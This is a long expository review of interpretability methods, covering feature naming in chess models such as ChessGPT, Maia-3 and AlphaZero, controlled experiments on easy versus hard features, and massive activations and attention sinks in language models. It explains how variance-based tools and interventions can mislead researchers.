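In their last experiment, Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the "+" that chess notation puts after a move that gives check, and let the text continue to the next full stop. The sign is redundant, since the moves already determine the position. ChessGPT predicted it correctly about 97 percent of the time when the text stopped just before it, so the network can work out that a move gives check. Without the "+", the 30 features almost never activated, although the board was the same, and the probability of a legal move fell from about 100 percent to 60 percent.

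The check features could also be named "the last move ended in a plus sign". Ordinary game records mark every check that doesn't end the game with a "+", so the two names agree on every position and an accuracy score can't distinguish them. But the notation can't be the whole explanation, because a "+" doesn't show which piece gives check, and several of the features respond differently to knights and rooks. Those features probably combine the sign with information about the board.

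Deleting the "+" may also have given the network misleading evidence that the king was safe, because a move without a "+" in the training games was almost never a check. A feature that tracked the network's overall estimate of being in check could stop activating for that reason. A useful second test would be to add a "+" to moves that don't give check, which should activate a feature that follows the notation but not one that follows the board.

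The remaining legal moves are evidence that ChessGPT has some information about the check outside these features. Kutasov and Steinberg would have expected the share of legal moves to drop below 60 percent if ChessGPT had chosen at random among moves that would be legal without the check. For example, if a position had 30 such moves and four of them answered the check, a random choice would be legal 13 percent of the time. They call the discrepancy surprising and do not explain it.

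### Where a knight fork becomes readable in Maia-3

Like its predecessor Maia-2, Maia-3 predicts the moves of human players at a given strength. It has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, and one token for each of the 64 squares. In a series of posts from the summer of 2026, Litman looked for where its smallest version, with 5 million parameters, computes a knight fork. A fork is a move that attacks two valuable pieces at once. Litman used only forks of the king and queen, which usually win the queen because the opponent has to deal with the check first.

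Litman mainly used the logit lens, which feeds the residual stream from partway through the network directly to the final layer to get a provisional logit for every move. For each of 500 forks, Litman recorded where in the network the fork's logit first passed 2.5. In 92 percent of cases, this happened right after the attention step of layer 5.

Layer 5 could naturally be called "the layer where forks appear", but it might instead be where the network selects the best move, since a fork that wins a queen is nearly always the best move. It might also be where the network computes knight moves of any kind. Litman compared the forks with the model's second-best moves, and then edited the boards so that the same knight move attacked only one target or none.

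| Move | Gives check | Attacks the queen | First readable at layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight fork | Yes | Yes | 92% |
| Same move, queen removed | Yes | No | about 70% |
| Same move, king relocated | No | Yes | 32% |
| Same move, neither target | No | No | 6% |
| Second-best move | Varies | Varies | 18% |

The second-best moves became readable at many different depths, which counts against the idea that layer 5 settles good moves in general. The check-only moves are also evidence against it. About 71 percent of them became readable at layer 5, but only 34 percent were the model's top-ranked move, so at least 37 percent became readable there without being top-ranked.

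The four versions of the knight move also show that giving check matters more than attacking the queen. Giving check raises the share by 60 percentage points if the move attacks the queen and by 64 if it doesn't. Attacking the queen raises it by 22 points if the move gives check and by 26 if it doesn't. Most of the apparent fork signal came from a property that forks share with every other check. Because a check is a forcing move, Litman provisionally concluded that layer 5 resolves forcing moves and that a fork is the sharpest example.

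Litman also asked whether the fork's logit was more than the sum of its parts. If the network has a separate fork feature, the logit should exceed what check and the queen attack contribute on their own. The test statistic was

I = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

where each term is the average logit at a given depth. The last term restores the baseline, which the two subtractions would otherwise remove twice. I stayed near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 at the end. Litman concluded that the fork is mostly a combination of its two parts, at least as far as the logit lens can detect.

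The 2.5 threshold, which Litman calls somewhat arbitrary, limits what we can conclude from the percentages. A stronger move may have a higher logit at every depth and so pass any fixed threshold earlier. Removing the queen also changes which side is winning and which other moves are good. Part of the difference between 92 and 70 percent could therefore come from the strength of the move or the rest of the position.

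### Removing head 5

Each layer of this version of Maia-3 has eight attention heads, which work in parallel and each bring information from other squares in a different way. Head 5 in layer 5 stood out because its built-in geometric pattern looks like a knight's move. In one example, it directed 24 percent of the attention from the knight's square to the square where the knight would land. An even spread over the board would give each square 1.6 percent.

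Litman removed each head's output in turn on 100 forks. Removing head 5 lowered the fork's logit by 2.94 on average, and the fork stopped being the model's top-ranked move in 62 positions. Removing any other head in the layer changed the average logit by at most 0.14 and displaced the fork from first place in at most 11 positions. A drop of 2.94 divides a move's odds by about 19, so a fork with a probability of 90 percent would fall to 32 percent if nothing else changed.

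Litman found where forks become readable, identified one head there, head 5, and showed that removing it hurts the network on forks far more than removing its neighbours does. This doesn't establish that head 5 is a fork detector, because every fork in the experiment was also a knight move. Litman pointed out this confound and tried a few other moves. The head seemed to matter for an ordinary strong knight move, but not for a quiet knight move in the opening or for a pawn fork of the king and queen.

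The last post in the series reports larger tests. The table gives the average change in a move's logit when head 5 is removed. A negative number means the head had been raising the move's logit, and a positive number means the head had been lowering it.

| Move | Change in logit without head 5 |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | −2.94 |
| Favoured knight move with a real threat | −0.67 |
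| Favoured quiet knight move | −0.30 |
| Hollow knight attack on a pawn | −0.11 |
| Hollow knight attack on a bishop | −0.01 |
| Pawn fork of king and queen | +0.10 |
| Hollow knight attack on a rook | +0.13 |
| Unlikely knight move with a real threat | +0.27 |
| Hollow knight attack on a queen | +0.56 |
| Unlikely quiet knight move | +0.78 |

The 250 pawn forks rule out the original name, because the head has almost no effect on them even though they involve the same tactic, targets and check as the knight forks. They also count against the forcing-move interpretation of this head, since a pawn fork of the king is just as forcing as a knight fork.

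The positive numbers are evidence that the head does more than compute how knights move, since a head that did only that should support every knight move. Hollow attacks are knight moves that attack a piece without seriously threatening it, for example because another piece defends it. There were 400 for each type of target. The head suppresses hollow attacks on queens and, more weakly, on rooks, has no measurable effect on those against bishops, and slightly supports those against pawns. Litman renamed it a "knight move auditor", a component that grades knight moves and strongly suppresses pointless ones.

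The revised name fits far more of the evidence, but some of that evidence is partly circular. Litman counted a move as good if the model ranked it first, and as bad if the model ranked it low and gave it a probability of at most 2 percent. Head 5 contributes to those rankings. A knight move is more likely to rank first when the head supports it and near the bottom when the head suppresses it, so choosing moves by rank would produce some difference between good and bad moves even if the head's output were unrelated to move quality. Labels from a separate chess engine would avoid this problem.

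The hollow attacks are better evidence because they don't depend on the model's ranking, but their definition fits queens poorly. A queen is worth more than a knight, so a knight that attacks one usually creates a real threat even if another piece defends the queen. The hollow queen attacks may therefore include many moves that fail for some other reason, such as leaving the knight where an enemy pawn can take it. The head could then be responding to this weakness rather than to the target's value.

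### Why the causal effect did not justify the name

Removing head 5 showed which head in layer 5 these moves depend on, and the other seven heads were the right controls for that. Calling the head a "fork detector" implies that it responds to forks and not to other moves. The experiment could not test this claim because every input was a knight fork. Repeating the removal on ten thousand more knight forks would have made the estimate of −2.94 more precise, but it would not have shown whether the head also responds to other moves.

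The size of the effect didn't prevent the error either. Knight forks have the largest effect in the table, so anyone who ranked knight moves by their dependence on head 5 would probably have found forks at the top and named the head after them. Litman reached the same name by choosing forks first. Both approaches lead to the error because they show only one end of a scale that runs from very good knight moves to pointless ones.

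Interventions also have practical problems. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes tests on a chess model with four "thought" positions for intermediate processing. Filling these with the model's own padding vector, a seemingly neutral replacement, did more harm than deleting them. The effect of a deletion was too small to detect with 100 chess positions but was statistically significant with 1,000 (p = 0.021). Litman's effect of −2.94 is large enough that 100 positions are sufficient. But subtracting a head's whole output also removes the part that is the same for every move. Replacing the output with its average would show how much that part matters.

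### A larger Maia-3 and the role of confidence

The name "knight move auditor" applies to one head in one network. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, later removed each of the 128 heads of a 23-million-parameter Maia-3 model. In that model, two other heads, one in layer 5 and one in layer 7, together accounted for 30 percent of the total effect on knight forks when the model imitated strong players.

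The layer-5 head in the larger model also attends in the pattern of a knight's move, but appearance alone is weak evidence. In the small model, one built-in pattern looked exactly like a bishop's moves but had no connection with where bishop moves became readable.

This follow-up also tested whether confidence could explain its main result. Maia-3 takes a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, as an input, so Litman could vary the rating without changing any weights. For each rating, Litman computed the average layer on which a move depends:

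average layer = Σ (layer × effect of removing its heads) / Σ (effect of removing its heads)

Between ratings of 700 and 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks that the model ranked first at every rating. For pawn, bishop and rook forks, it moved about half a layer deeper.

Confidence alone might change where the effects occur, without forks having any special role. Strong players find forks more reliably, so the model becomes more confident in them as the rating rises. This is similar to the explanation of the king token in terms of certainty. Litman checked moves that become less likely at higher ratings. The probability of the best alternative to the fork fell from 13 to 15 percent to 6 to 9 percent, but its average layer still moved 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper. Blunders that lose a piece also became much less likely and moved by similar amounts.

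The control makes a simple confidence explanation unlikely but does not rule out every version of it. Litman measured the effects on logits but measured confidence as probability, and a move's probability can fall while its logit rises if the logits of other moves rise more. Plotting the change in depth against the change in each move's own logit would address this mismatch.

The larger model also provided evidence on whether a fork is more than the sum of its parts. With both targets, the king and queen, on the board, the average layer for knight moves shifted by 0.86. It shifted by 0.40 for check alone and 0.34 for the queen attack alone, a total of 0.74. Litman considers this consistent with a fork feature that is more than its parts. But a knight move that attacked two other pieces shifted by 0.56, more than either part alone, so attacking any two pieces at once may explain some of the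 fork's extra shift. These shifts are in layer depth, so they don't contradict the earlier finding that the logits of the parts roughly add up.

### A placebo for the pin direction

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* replaced one direction in activation space with another, whereas Litman's controls replaced one type of move with another. The paper is about the absolute pin, in which a piece stands between its own king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen. The piece may not leave that line, because doing so would expose the king.

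*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* is a case study of a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that chooses moves without searching ahead. A linear probe detected pins in its activations much better than three baselines: a probe on the raw board, a probe on an untrained copy of the network and a probe trained on random labels. The raw-board and random-label baselines resemble the controls in the AlphaZero probing study. The comparison with the untrained copy shows that training made pins easier to read from the activations.

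An intervention along the pin direction, based on the average difference in activations between positions with and without a pin, changed the network's estimate of how good the position was. This looks like evidence that the network uses its representation of pins to evaluate positions.

The placebo was a direction for a broader property, a king in line with an enemy bishop, rook or queen. Every absolute pin has this property, but so do many positions without a pin, such as one where two or three pieces stand between an enemy rook and the king. At the same strength, the placebo direction changed the output more than the pin direction did.

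The placebo and pin directions are nearly at right angles, so overlap between them is unlikely to explain why a push along the placebo direction has the larger effect. As an invented example, suppose their cosine is 0.1. Moving the activations 10 units along the placebo direction then moves them only 1 unit along the pin direction. The network's response would have to be highly nonlinear for that 1 unit to have a larger effect than a 10-unit push along the pin direction.

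The network may rely more on the general alignment than on pins, or its evaluation may be sensitive to many directions that correspond to real properties of a position. The placebo result is consistent with both explanations, and under either, a change in the evaluation is weak evidence that the network uses pins in particular.

Random directions would have been an easier test, because in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any small set of directions the network uses. Almost any meaningful direction will therefore have a larger effect. This also weakens the comparison in Sandmann and colleagues' study of Leela, where four concept directions did much better than random ones but all four changed puzzle results in a similar way. A placebo direction for a related concept is harder to outperform and tests more directly whether the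 name fits.

Another control concerned which output to measure. The network sorts its evaluations into buckets, and the intervention often changed an evaluation's bucket but rarely changed the network's top move. A change of bucket can be very small. If each bucket covered one percentage point of winning chances, an increase from 54.9% to 55.1% would count. If the intervention raised the evaluation of every move by the same amount, all of them could change buckets while their order stayed the same. Litman's result for head 5 is stronger in this respect, since removing the head changed the top move in 62 of 100 positions.

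The probe also worked best at a different layer from the intervention, both in the 270-million-parameter network and in a smaller one with 9 million. The layer where a concept is easiest to read is therefore a poor guide to where a change will have the most effect. Lomasov and colleagues likewise found that their probes read human concepts best in the early layers of a 270-million-parameter network, but they attribute its superior play to the deeper layers.

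### AlphaZero's unnamed factors

The research on AlphaZero is useful for a different reason, because it left most of the features it found unnamed. AlphaZero is a convolutional network that learned chess by playing against itself. Each layer combines information from neighbouring squares. Besides using the probes, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* searches for features without starting from any human concept.

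It used non-negative matrix factorisation, a relative of principal component analysis. Each square has 256 activations at each layer, none of them negative. The method approximates this vector z as a weighted sum of 36 factors:

z ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₃₆f₃₆

The factors f are the same for every square and position, while the weights w vary. Neither can contain negative numbers, so a factor has no opposite end with an unrelated meaning. The factors also need not be at right angles. But the method chooses the factors and weights to minimise the total squared error, which large variations still dominate, and the researchers must choose the number of factors in advance.

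McGrath, Kapishnikov and their co-authors fitted the factors on 10,000 randomly chosen positions, separately for each of the network's 20 blocks, which gave 720 factors in total. They then drew 50 positions at random and displayed each factor's weight on every square. Readers can see where a factor is weak or absent as well as where it is strong, so they are less likely to accept a name that fits only the extreme cases. However, a property that occurs in 1 percent of positions has a 60 percent chance of being missing from a random sample of 50.

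Some factors were readable, including two that corresponded to diagonal moves by the player and by the opponent. In the first layer, these two included only moves of up to three squares. The architecture gives an independent reason to expect this limit, because information can travel only a short distance in each layer and the network needs several layers to work out longer moves. A factor in layer 3 appeared to count how many opposing pieces could move to each square.

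Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the wrong number of factors, that activations may no longer correspond to the square they are stored at, or that the factors may represent something too complex to recognise without looking at earlier layers. The named factors fit their names in most of the random positions, but not all. McGrath and colleagues consider an interpretation definitive only once it has been validated quantitatively, ideally by changing the input, as Kutasov and Steinberg did when they deleted the "+" and Litman did when removing the queen.

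Their analysis of single activations gives a small example of how a correlation can mislead. They measured how strongly each activation varied with the presence of each piece on each square, using 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One first-layer activation centred on e4 responded to a particular arrangement of pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with empty squares in front of them. The picture of its correlations also showed rooks on a1 and a8. At this layer, an activation centred on e4 receives information only from e4 and its eight neighbours, so it cannot respond to either rook. The rooks appeared because the arrangement occurs mainly in certain openings, before the rooks have moved. An activation in a deeper layer can receive information from the whole board, so the same picture there would not show whether the rooks mattered.

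## A controlled experiment with easy and hard features

In the chess studies, nobody knew in advance what the network computed. A researcher who found no sign of king safety in the first principal component couldn't tell whether the network lacked the concept or represented it along a direction with little variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) avoided this problem by training small networks to output several chosen features of the same input. They then measured how much of the variance in the activations each feature explained.

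### Two features with the same job

Their first network was a multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers and no attention. Its input was a string of random bits, and it had two outputs:

easy feature = A

hard feature = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

A is one of the input bits, and W, X, Y and Z are four others. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of those four bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The remaining bits are noise. Flipping any one of the four bits flips the hard feature, so even someone who knows three of them can only guess the answer. The network can copy A to its output almost directly, but it has to combine the other four bits nonlinearly. (The main experiments fed in four copies of A, so that both features involved four inputs. A single copy gave similar results.)

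The two features were statistically independent, and each was 1 in half of the inputs. By the end of training, the network output both correctly for every held-out input.

Lampinen and colleagues then examined the 64 activations in the last hidden layer. The two features play the same role there, since each determines one output through a weighted sum of these activations. If variance were a good measure of importance, the two features should explain roughly equal shares of the variance.

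To measure those shares, the researchers used linear regression to predict the activations from a feature's value. A binary feature has only two values, so the prediction is simply the average activation vector of all inputs with the same value. The feature's explained variance is

R² = 1 − (average squared distance from the prediction) / (average squared distance from the overall mean)

They fitted the regression on one set of inputs and computed R² on another. As with the king token, a feature present in a share *q* of inputs that moves the average vector by a distance *D* contributes *q*(1 − *q*)*D*² to the variance.

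In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard feature only around 5 percent. Both features have *q* = 0.5, so this roughly tenfold difference in variance means that the easy feature moves the average activation vector about √10, or 3.2, times as far as the hard one.

The network can still output both features equally well because larger output weights can compensate for smaller movements in the activations. A movement one third as long has the same effect on a logit if the weights along it are three times as large. Lampinen and colleagues ran an intervention whose results fit this explanation. They took the difference between the average vectors with and without a feature and added multiples of it to the activations. A large enough addition flipped the output for that feature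 on every test input and did not change the other output, except when the addition along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. Smaller additions were enough to flip the output for the hard feature, so the output was more sensitive to the feature with less variance.

### What principal component analysis finds

A plot of the first two component scores showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature made no visible difference. Someone could correctly name the first component "A" and still wrongly conclude from the plot that the network computed nothing else. The top-activating examples wouldn't reveal the mistake, because about half of them would have an odd sum, as in any random sample.

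Features in natural data are seldom independent. If the easy and hard features usually occurred together, as forced king moves and danger to the king do, a researcher looking for the hard feature could easily name the component after it.

In the network with one easy feature, the hard feature appeared along the third component. In new networks trained with two, three and four easy features, it appeared along the fourth, fifth and sixth components, respectively. Lampinen and colleagues were surprised that a single easy feature took up two components when one would have been enough. They expect that in a realistic network with hundreds of features, the easier ones would completely hide some complex but important features in any typical plot.

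They also tested the output layer with only the leading components kept. In one network, two components were enough for perfect answers about the easy feature, but answers about the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four. When they deleted the leading components instead, answers about the easy feature failed first.

The problem also affects individual neurons. Most of the 64 units responded to the easy feature, and it tended to explain more of the variance than the hard feature did, even in units that carried information about the hard one. Ranking inputs by the activation of such a unit would mainly sort them by the easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness, because their training penalises squared error, which favours reconstructing high-variance features.

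### Why the easy feature explains more variance

Learning order is one possible cause of the gap in explained variance. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and a linear probe could decode it from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy. To separate learning order from difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature until they had mastered it and only then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more variance, overtaking the hard feature soon after the network began to learn the easy one. Training on the easy feature first changed little, since networks learn it first anyway.

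When the network learned both features together, the variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. A feature's explained variance can therefore rise during training without the network getting better at that feature.

Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. In a simpler case, a network can compute whether exactly one of two bits X and Y is 1 by combining "X or Y" with "not both", or by combining "X without Y" with "Y without X". The two routes produce different intermediate activations, and no transformation converts one set exactly into the other. A network that mixes such routes may devote a lot of variance to computing the hard feature, but spread it over directions that the feature's final value doesn't predict.

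To count this variance as well, the researchers repeated the regression with all 16 combinations of W, X, Y and Z in place of the hard feature's value. Any function of the four bits is a linear function of these combinations.

| Training | Hard feature measured by its value | Hard feature measured by all 16 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Easy feature far ahead | Easy feature still well ahead |
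| Hard feature first | Easy feature ahead by less | No gap, or a slight lead for the hard feature |

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that learning order and the variety of possible representations together explain the gap. But the variance explained by the 16 patterns includes variance unrelated to the answer, such as the effect of W alone. The patterns explained more variance than the easy feature even before training, when the network couldn't compute anything useful. The result in the last cell therefore shows that the four bits together affect the activations about as much as A does, but not that the network represents whether their sum is odd or even as strongly as it represents A.

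A feature's prevalence also affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, the network learned two easy and two hard features, and one of each kind had the value 1 in only 10 percent of inputs. The rarer feature explained less variance than the common one of the same difficulty, although the network output all four perfectly. The researchers attribute this to the network learning common features earlier, because they receive more training updates. Part of the effect is arithmetic, however. The factor *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.25 for a feature present half the time and 0.09 for one present 10 percent of the time. If both moved the activations equally far, the rare one would still contribute only 36 percent as much variance.

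The transformers in the study read a string of letters and then reported eight features of it, one at a time. In the decoder, the part that produces the output, features reported earlier explained more variance just before the output layer. The researchers shuffled the order of the features across 128 datasets, so the early features weren't systematically the easier ones. In the encoder, the part that reads the input, a feature's position in the output made little difference. A second set of transformers read English sentences, and there features with more possible answers seemed to explain more variance. In the decoder, the identity of the noun in a given role explained much more variance than whether that noun was singular or plural.

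The first component doesn't always contain the easiest feature, so researchers can't correct for all this by assuming that it does. In image networks with residual connections, shape explained more variance than colour, although the networks learned colour first. Adding two irrelevant objects to each picture reversed the order. In multilayer perceptrons, the hard feature explained slightly more variance when the researchers combined some common training algorithms, such as Adam, with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. In transformers that classified strings of brackets, a simple feature, the type of the first bracket, explained the most variance in the decoder, but the maximum nesting depth explained the most in the encoder.

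### Simplified models that fail on new data

Low-variance directions can also seem unnecessary until the inputs change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer transformer on strings of balanced brackets, such as "([])[]", with 20 types of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one still open. Its second attention layer does this by comparing a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each earlier token and attending to the best matches.

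They used singular value decomposition, which gives the principal components if the data are centred, to find a few leading directions, and replaced these 32-entry vectors with their projections onto those directions. With only four directions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions almost 100 percent of the time on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect.

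The leading directions seem to capture a coarse version of the information the network needs. One of them separates odd nesting depths from even ones (depth is the number of brackets still open). This helps narrow the search, because the depth of the matching bracket must have the right parity, but it leaves several candidates. The simplified network tended to attend to brackets whose depth was wrong by an even number. "Odd or even depth" would be a reasonable name for that direction, but a researcher who assumed it described the network's whole method would underestimate how well the network handles new strings.

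A different simplification led to the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues made the attention layer put all its weight on the best match. This simplification uses no principal components and no data. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the simplified network did slightly better than the original, which was about 75 percent accurate.

The researchers found similar gaps in four-layer transformers trained only on Java code to predict the next character. They reduced the query and key vectors of one attention head at a time to fewer directions, then measured how often the prediction stayed the same on characters that the original network had predicted correctly. Agreement was lower for JavaScript, PHP and Go than for Java. The largest gaps came when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. With 16 of 64 directions left in one head, agreement on these words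 was 75 percent for Java and as low as 61 percent for an unfamiliar language. That head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket to close.

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The leading directions came from familiar data, so they may omit directions that vary only in new data. Including new data in the analysis would fix this. A feature can also be present in all the data but explain too little variance to appear among the leading directions, as happened with the hard feature in the two-output network. More data wouldn't help in that case.

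### Whether "bias" is the right word

In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues ask whether they should call these results biases, since the easy and hard features require different computations and the difference in variance has consequences. For example, they trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. They keep the word "bias" because methods such as principal component analysis lead people to biased conclusions about what the network computes, whether or not the activations themselves are called biased.

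The paper doesn't conclude that studying activations is pointless. The easy feature was easy to find and did control one of the outputs, so a researcher who found it would have learned something true but incomplete about the network. The experiment shows only that two equally important features can differ tenfold in explained variance. In a network where features have unequal roles, the high-variance ones may well be more important on average.

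Interventions only partly solve the problem, because researchers usually use the same variance-based tools to choose what to intervene on. A large change along one direction can also overwhelm the contribution of another. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts the known features control. In the two-output network, researchers would quickly notice the missing feature, because changing the easy feature never changes the second output.

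Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The final answer is correct even though every intermediate result looks meaningless without the key. This shows that a system can compute with features that no simple analysis of its internal states would find. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, and the researchers suggest that similar constraints may push neural networks towards more readable representations.

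### Tests in larger language models

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were tiny and their tasks artificial. Deeper perceptrons had somewhat larger gaps between the easy and hard features, and width made little difference, but this is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters. They point to compatible results from larger image classifiers trained on photographs. For language models, *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) applies the same idea to the language of a text. Its hypothesis is that a model learns to represent the language early, and that the language dominates the activations, if it is easy to recognise and useful for prediction. Facts learned in one language can then be hard to recall in another. The language of a text would be another generic situational factor, probably a common one in multilingual data.

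Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, tested the link between variance and importance more directly in six language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two of the 768 principal components explain 90 percent of the variance. This concentration may partly reflect the very large activations that a few tokens produce in many language models. Removing the variation along both components did not visibly worsen the model's predictions on a sample passage. Quemy also shifted the activations by the same distance along different directions and measured the change in the predicted probabilities in nats, a unit of information.

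| Directions | Average change in the output |
|---|---|
| Eight chosen for their effect on predictions | 6.0 |
| Eight random directions | 0.56 |
| Eight with the most variance | 0.12 |

The first row is unsurprising, given how Quemy chose the directions. The other two rows are more informative, because even random directions had almost five times the effect of the high-variance ones. Pushes of equal size understate the influence of directions along which the activations naturally vary a lot, but the removal test doesn't have this problem and supports the same conclusion.

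In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models, however, Quemy found that the directions with the most variance were roughly the ones that mattered most for prediction. One Qwen model had a perplexity of 183 when it kept the 32 directions with the most variance and 189 when it kept 32 chosen for their effect on the logits. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better.) But in the middle layers of the Qwen models, a single direction again accounted for more than 90 percent of the variance. Whether variance is a good guide to a direction's importance depends on the model and the layer, so researchers have to check it for the activations they are studying.

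All six models also needed 70 to 90 percent of their directions to keep perplexity within 5 percent of normal. This complicates another common test, in which researchers keep only the leading components and measure how much worse the model performs. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept eight components, with about 95 percent of the variance, in the middle layers of GPT-2, and perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. With 256 components and 99.9 percent of the variance, it was still 145. The last 0.1 percent of the variance matters, but the test doesn't show that variance selects the wrong directions, because any eight directions might have done as badly. In Quemy's test on GPT-2 small, perplexity rose from 29 to 269 with the 32 highest-variance directions and to 236 with 32 chosen for their effect on the logits, so most of the increase came from keeping so few directions.

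Salfati also compared two sets of 128 directions in Mistral 7B, those with the most variance in a middle layer and those that correlated best with the final layer. They overlapped by only 4 percent. Two random sets of that size in a space of 4,096 dimensions would share about 3 percent, so a direction's variance is almost no help in predicting whether it is in the second set. But correlation ignores scale, which makes a low overlap more likely. Salfati's own definition of importance, variance multiplied by sensitivity, would instead make the high-variance directions the most important in GPT-2, where Salfati reports that sensitivity is about equal in all directions.

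## First tokens and very large activations in language models

In the middle layers of many language models, a few tokens account for most of the variance in activations. The first token of a text is usually one of them, whatever the word. The first principal component can therefore mostly reflect whether a token comes first in the text.

### One token in a thousand

Suppose a researcher records activation vectors for texts of 1,000 tokens each. In this invented example, the first token of every text has the value 1,000 in one entry, and all other tokens have zero there. The variances of all the other entries add up to 800. By the formula used for the king token, *q*(1 − *q*)*a*², the one entry has variance

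0.001 × 0.999 × 1,000² = 999

If this entry is uncorrelated with the others, it forms a principal component by itself. That component must be the first, because its variance is 999 and no other component can have a variance above 800. It explains 999/1,799, or about 56 percent, of the total variance. The entry's mean is 1, so first tokens score 999 on this component and all other tokens score −1.

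The top-activating examples are then all first tokens, which fill the first 10,000 places if there are 10,000 texts. If the texts are news reports, the list might include "Police", "Scientists" and "Ministers", and the researcher might name the component "people in the news". If the software happened to return the opposite sign, the top of the list would contain ordinary tokens tied at a score of 1, and any pattern in them would be due to chance.

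The explained variance also depends on the length of the text chunks. With 100-token chunks, the same entry would explain 93 percent of the variance, and with 10,000-token chunks only 11 percent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a real model, Pythia-160M. The first component's share fell from 88 percent with 128-token chunks to 67 percent with 512-token chunks and 33 percent with 2,049-token chunks.

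### Which tokens are affected

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave very large activations their usual name in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, a short input produced about 40,000 activations, of which at most four were massive. The largest was 2,622, and the median was 0.2. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest was 7,100. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes activations in Gemma-3 that exceeded 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and so became infinities.

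The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B were always in the same two entries of the vector. They occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B had them only at the first token. In Mixtral and several other models, they also occurred at other delimiters and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

Moving a token to different positions can show whether the token or its position matters for massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put every token in the vocabulary at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of the tokens developed massive activations there, and the exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. Tokens rarely developed massive activations at later positions. This rules out names like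 "people in the news" for a component that these activations dominate.

Delisle and Tan's results also show that such a component reveals little about a text. They trained linear probes on four classification tasks, including sentiment and news topic. Probes on GPT-2's full activations were 80 percent accurate on average. Removing the first component made no difference, and probes on that component alone reached only 38 percent, little better than guessing.

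### How a first token becomes so large

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace the growth through three steps.

1. These models read from left to right, so the first token can attend only to itself. The early attention layers therefore apply the same linear transformation to it in every text, which moves its vector towards one particular direction.
2. One or two early MLPs greatly amplify that direction. For a few entries, the output is roughly λ(s · h)², where h is the normalised input, s is the direction and λ is very large. Doubling the input's extent along s quadruples the output. These entries share almost the same s, so they grow together and keep nearly fixed ratios to each other.
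3. Later layers inherit the large values through the residual stream until one or more of the last layers subtract them.

Full stops and line breaks go through a similar process, because they attend mostly to themselves in some early attention heads. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the growth is sudden, with massive activations emerging within one layer. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, attribute these activations to a single entry in the input to one MLP. The entry's position is fixed for each model. This is compatible with the three steps if the entry dominates the direction s, though the two accounts may differ in detail.

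### Attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations are often attention sinks, which means that they receive heavy attention from other tokens regardless of their own content. The normalisation before each attention step helps to explain this. For example, an invented 4,096-entry vector with one entry of 2,600, one of 1,500 and the rest around 0.2 has a length of about 3,000. A common type of normalisation rescales it to a length of 64, so the two large entries become 55 and 32 and the rest shrink to about 0.004, leaving almost nothing specific to the token.

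Attention heads therefore receive nearly identical inputs from all such tokens and compute nearly the same key for them in every text. A head can learn queries that match this key, which is useful when it has nothing relevant to retrieve, because each token's attention weights must still add up to 100 percent. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention to these tokens adds almost the same vector at every position, like a constant term in an equation.

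But language models can have attention sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and varied the normalisation. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (the usual design) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
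| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Before and after, but on the input side only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function applied to each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

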